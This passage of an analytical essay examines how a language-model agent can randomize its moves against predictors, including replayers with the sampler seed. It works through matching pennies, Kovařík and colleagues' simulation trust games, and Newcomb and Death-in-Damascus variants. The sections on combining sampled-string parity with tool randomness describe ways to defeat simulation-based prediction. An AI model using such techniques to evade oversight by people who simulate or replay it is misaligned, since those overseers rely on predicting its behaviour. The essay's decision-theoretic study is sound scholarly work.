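In those rounds the replayed sum is correct. In the other 40% at least one character differs, and one character is enough. The codes of "7fG2" add up to 278, an even number, while those of "7fG3" add up to 279. The characters after the mismatch usually change as well, so the replayed total says almost nothing about the real one, and the predictor is right half the time by luck:

g = 0.60 + 0.40 / 2 = 0.80

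A 2% error per token has become a 20% error in the move.

Reasoning before the string makes the string harder to predict, because a mismatch anywhere in the reasoning also changes the string. The right-hand column of the next table uses 99.9%, which is realistic for a copy running on the same type of GPU and software.

| Reasoning before the string | Tokens that must match | Seed holder is right, at 98% per token | Seed holder is right, at 99.9% per token |
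|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 25 tokens | 50 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 100 tokens | 125 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 500 tokens | 525 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,025 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A full replayer predicts correctly every time in every row. The agent's protection therefore comes from flaws in the predictor's copy of it, and better equipment removes most of that protection.

These figures are rough and may be too high or too low. Real mismatches cluster, which helps the predictor, but the characters of a random string are far less certain than ordinary text, so a rounding error is more likely to change one of them.

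### Combining two sources

An agent that doesn't know which predictor it faces can combine two sources. It takes one bit from each and uses 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ.

Suppose the predictor knows the first bit and it is 1. The result is then 0 if the second bit is 1, and 1 if the second bit is 0. If the second bit is fair and independent of everything the predictor knows, each result has probability one half. The same argument works with the bits swapped, so the predictor gains nothing unless it knows both.

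If the predictor knows each bit only partly, with guessing probabilities g₁ and g₂, it guesses the sum correctly when both guesses are right or both are wrong:

g = g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)

If one bit is the parity of a sampled string and the other is a number from the operating system, a full replayer has g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0.5, which gives 0.5. A predictor that has the tool's state but not the sampler's seed has g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 1, which also gives 0.5. To win, a predictor must be able to reproduce both sources.

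Two strings from the same model help much less. Against the seed holder above, each has a g of 0.80, so their sum has a g of 0.68. A single string of 50 tokens has the same g, because adding a second string only increases the amount of text the seed holder has to replay correctly. A full replayer still scores 1.

A predictor's accuracy also depends on how the agent combines the bits. If the agent played heads only when both bits were 1, it would play heads a quarter of the time, and a predictor that saw neither bit could be right in 75% of rounds by always guessing tails. A predictor that saw a 0 in the first bit would be certain of tails.

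Independence is the easiest condition to break. If both bits come from fresh copies of one cloned machine, they may be identical, and then the sum is always 0. The operator of a dishonest tool can also break independence by reading the agent's string before returning a number, then picking the number that produces the move it wants. Fetching the number before writing the string is therefore safer. This order stops an operator that has only the weights, provided the string's parity is fair whatever number the tool returned. It doesn't stop a full replayer that also controls the tool, because that operator can try both values, replay the string that each would lead to, and return the one that produces the move it wants.

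### When the predictor knows the odds but not the draw

In matching pennies, a predictor that knows only the odds bets on the more likely side, and it gains nothing when the odds are 50:50. In other situations it may have better options, such as refusing to deal with the agent or withholding a prize from anyone who randomizes. Whether unpredictability helps the agent then depends on the predictor's rule for acting on its forecast.

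Kovařík and colleagues analyze this for Alice, who can pay a fixed cost to simulate Bob's robot before playing. They call it mixed-strategy simulation if she learns only the probabilities of the robot's moves, and pure-strategy simulation if she learns its actual move. She then plays her best reply, breaking ties in Bob's favor. Bob knows this when he chooses a robot, and he may choose at random among several.

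The main example is a loan. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000, which would earn a profit of $40,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, they split the profit. If it defects, it keeps her $100,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Once Alice has lent the money, Bob always does better by defecting, so without simulation she walks out.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to see the robot's exact move. She can't do this every time, because Bob would then always cooperate, she would save money by trusting him blindly, and he would start to defect. In equilibrium, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, while Alice trusts him blindly 20% of the time and simulates otherwise. She expects $17,600 and he expects $20,000, so both do much better than with no loan. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in an earlier paper, from 2023, that pure-strategy simulation helps in a class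 of trust games like this one.

Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help here at all. Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice, having simulated it, will still lend. He can keep lowering the rate as long as lending is worth more to her than walking out. With p as the rate of cooperation, and in thousands of dollars, lending earns her

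20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

which reaches zero at p = 83.3%. At that rate she has no profit left to cover the $2,000 she spent on the simulation, so she stops simulating. Without it Bob defects and Alice walks out. The robot's private randomness has ruined the deal for Bob as well, because it lets him shave his promises until they are worth nothing.

The outcome is better if Alice can also trust him partially, for example by running the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars.

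| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Partial trust | Alice 10, Bob 10 | Alice −25, Bob 25 |
| Walk out | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Bob now has to stop earlier, at a cooperation rate of 75/85, or 88.2%, because below that Alice switches from full to partial trust, which costs him money. At exactly 88.2% she still expects to make about $5,900 from full trust. If simulation costs $2,000, the payoffs balance when Bob sends the 88.2% robot in 92% of games and a robot that always defects in the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise offers partial trust. She expects about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. If simulation cost less, Bob would send the defecting robot proportionally less often.

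Kovařík and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In any game where Bob's robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The robot can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one Bob wants Alice to make, and leave her with no more from that move than she could have guaranteed herself. Mixed-strategy simulation does create such an equilibrium in partial-trust games if Bob earns enough from full trust and some lesser degree of trust gives Alice a better ratio of gain to risk. It can also help when the players have to pick the same venture before the question of trust arises, and each prefers a different one.

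They also find games where everyone does better if the predictor knows less. Suppose Bob has to keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can foresee his exact choices, she can foresee the password and empty the account, so he never does business with her. If she can foresee only the odds of each choice, a random password keeps the money safe, and she can still check how often his robot cooperates. An agent that hides its draw but reveals its odds could therefore be a better partner than a fully transparent one.

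These theorems are about which equilibria exist, and they don't guarantee that the players will reach the better one. Every equilibrium of the original game, including the one where Alice walks out, remains an equilibrium when she gains the option of mixed-strategy simulation. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation helps is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large game.

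### Newcomb's problem with a randomizing chooser

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor predicted that the chooser would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. The prediction is final before the chooser starts deciding.

A chooser might try to spoil the forecast by tossing a coin. Nozick dealt with this in a note: if the being foresees that somebody will consciously randomize, it leaves the second box empty. Consider a chooser who takes one box with a probability of 51% and both with a probability of 49%. A predictor that sees those odds but not the draw could act on the likelier choice and fill the box. The chooser then expects

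1,000,000 + 0.49 × 1,000 = $1,000,490

which is $490 more than somebody who reliably takes one box. Under Nozick's rule the opaque box is empty and the chooser expects 0.49 × 1,000 = $490. The odds are the same and so is the predictor's knowledge, but the chooser's expected winnings differ by a million dollars.

| What the predictor does | Always takes one box | Takes one box 51% of the time | Takes one box 49% of the time |
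|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the likelier choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000,490 | $510 |
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes | $1,000,000 | $490 | $510 |
| Foresees the draw itself | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $490,510 |

In the top row, a chooser at 51% exploits the predictor, while one at 49% loses nearly everything. Exploiting the predictor therefore requires a chooser that can control the odds precisely and a predictor that can measure them precisely. A predictor that estimated the odds by repeatedly running a copy of the chooser would need about 10,000 runs for 51% to be two standard errors above 50%.

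Nozick's rule avoids all this because it depends on the chooser's method. His examples of randomizing include flipping a coin and deciding by whether the next object one happens to see is blue. A predictor that knew which object came next could predict the second choice perfectly, but the box would still be empty. It's less clear how the rule applies to a language model agent that never tries to randomize but whose sampler chooses between the two options at 80:20 odds. On a strict reading of "consciously", this agent escapes the penalty, even though it is harder to predict than someone who uses the blue-object method when the predictor knows which object comes next.

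The bottom row of the table resembles Leslie's (1991) version of the problem, in which the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times. He often decided at the last moment and as randomly as he could, but a signed message in the opaque box showed every time that the predictor had foreseen his choice. He therefore has little reason to think that deciding at random hides it from the predictor. Against such a predictor, each percentage point of probability that he moves from taking one box to taking both costs him $9,990 on average.

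### Death in Damascus with a coin

In a third kind of case, the predictor wants to match the agent, as in matching pennies, but fixes its move long beforehand. The best-known version is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death is coming for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Death is an excellent predictor and works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly gives the city he will be in. The more confident the man is that he'll go to one city, the better the other looks.

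Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a coin to the case. For a small fee, the man can let a coin toss decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will pay for the toss but not how the coin will land. Ahmed meant the case as an objection to causal decision theory, which holds that people should choose the act that would bring about the best results, treating whatever they can't affect as fixed. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, holds that they should choose the act that would be the best news.

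Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put numbers on it. The man values his life at $1,000, the coin costs $1, and travel is free. Let q be the probability he gives to Death being in Damascus. By causal reasoning his options are worth

staying: 1,000(1 − q)
going to Aleppo: 1,000q
tossing the coin: 500 − 1 = 499

Whatever q is, at least one of the two options, staying or going, is worth 500 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends the coin. Yet people who buy the coin survive half the time, and everyone else dies. Ahmed concluded that the theory is wrong, and Soares and Levinstein agree that the man should clearly buy the coin.

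Their paper also covers a man who decides by flipping a mental coin. They call it pseudo-random because he can find no pattern in it but Death knows how it will land, so he dies every time. A full replayer can likewise predict the result when a language model agent takes the parity of its own string. The merchant's coin, by contrast, is like a tool whose state the replayer doesn't have.

Soares and Levinstein propose functional decision theory as a remedy. It tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. Death's location then depends on what the man's procedure would decide, and buying the coin removes that dependence. They admit that the theory lacks a full account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output than it does.

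Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts Ahmed's calculation but denies that buying the coin is rational. One objection is that a man who is exactly undecided might randomize in his own head for free, so he has no reason to pay a merchant. This objection works only if Death can't foresee the internal toss either. Ahmed's case needs Death to foresee it, but Lu doubts that Death could. Statistics about the man's past wouldn't cover such an unusual situation, and a perfect simulation of his reasoning would stop at the same indecision, since the final pick looks random even to him.

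A language model agent's final pick comes from a sampler, so it can look random to the agent even though someone with the seed and the serving conditions can compute it exactly. Lu finds such a predictor hard to believe in. That doubt might be right for a person, but for a language model agent the predictor is just a full replayer.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots by reading the kicker's movements, and the kicker can use a gadget that randomizes his direction but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper predicts at the last moment, so the kicker should use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper predicts as the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu argues that the gadget is useless in the second case because it can't change a decision the goalkeeper has already made, and that the same is true of Death's appointment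 book.

But if the 99% record still holds for kickers without the gadget, they score once in a hundred attempts, while kickers who use it score about fifty times in a hundred. Lu concedes that people who follow causal decision theory would do badly against Death, but blames the situation for punishing a rational choice. The two sides therefore agree about who survives but disagree about whether survival rates are the test of a rational choice. An operator who only wants the agent to win can buy the coin without settling that question, because the average is $499 with the coin and nothing without it.

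In an abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Ahmed's paper, Boris Kment (2023) accepts that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory and Ahmed's examples support the evidential one, and argues for a new account that gets both right. Another abstract there, by Thomas Icard (2021), notes that standard Bayesian reasoning justifies randomizing essentially only to break ties. The sums above show why. If the other side's move is fixed whatever the agent does, a coin toss earns the average of the two pure options, which can't exceed the better of them. The coin beats both only when the predictor's move varies with how the agent chooses.

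A blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, distinguishes how well Death can predict the coin from how well he can predict the man's own tie-break. The tie-break is whatever settles the man's choice when he is exactly undecided. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and using the coin costs a small fee d.

| What Death can foresee | Average for an undecided man who lets the tie-break settle it | Average for a man who follows evidential decision theory |
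|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

For a language model agent, the tie-break is its own sampled text and the coin is a tool. A weights holder can foresee neither, so paying for the tool wastes the fee if the agent's own odds are even. Against a full replayer without the tool's state, only the tool works. In the second row, an opponent that has copied the tool's state but lacks the sampler's seed can beat an agent that uses the tool, but not one that relies on its own string.

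Only the third row is a problem for causal decision theory, and the post argues that even there the theory doesn't recommend staying undecided. A man who is undecided can be certain of dying, so any choice looks better to him than staying undecided. But once he settles on a city, the other one looks better, and once he settles on the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better because it saves the fee. No choice is stable, but the coin is the best of them by the post's measure.

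The post also makes the penalty harsher, so that a man who tosses the coin loses his arms. Suppose he is fairly sure that he'll toss it. Death can't have foreseen the result, so walking straight to Aleppo appears to offer the same even chance of survival without the loss of his arms. But if he is the sort of man who acts on this reasoning, Death has foreseen that and is waiting in Aleppo.
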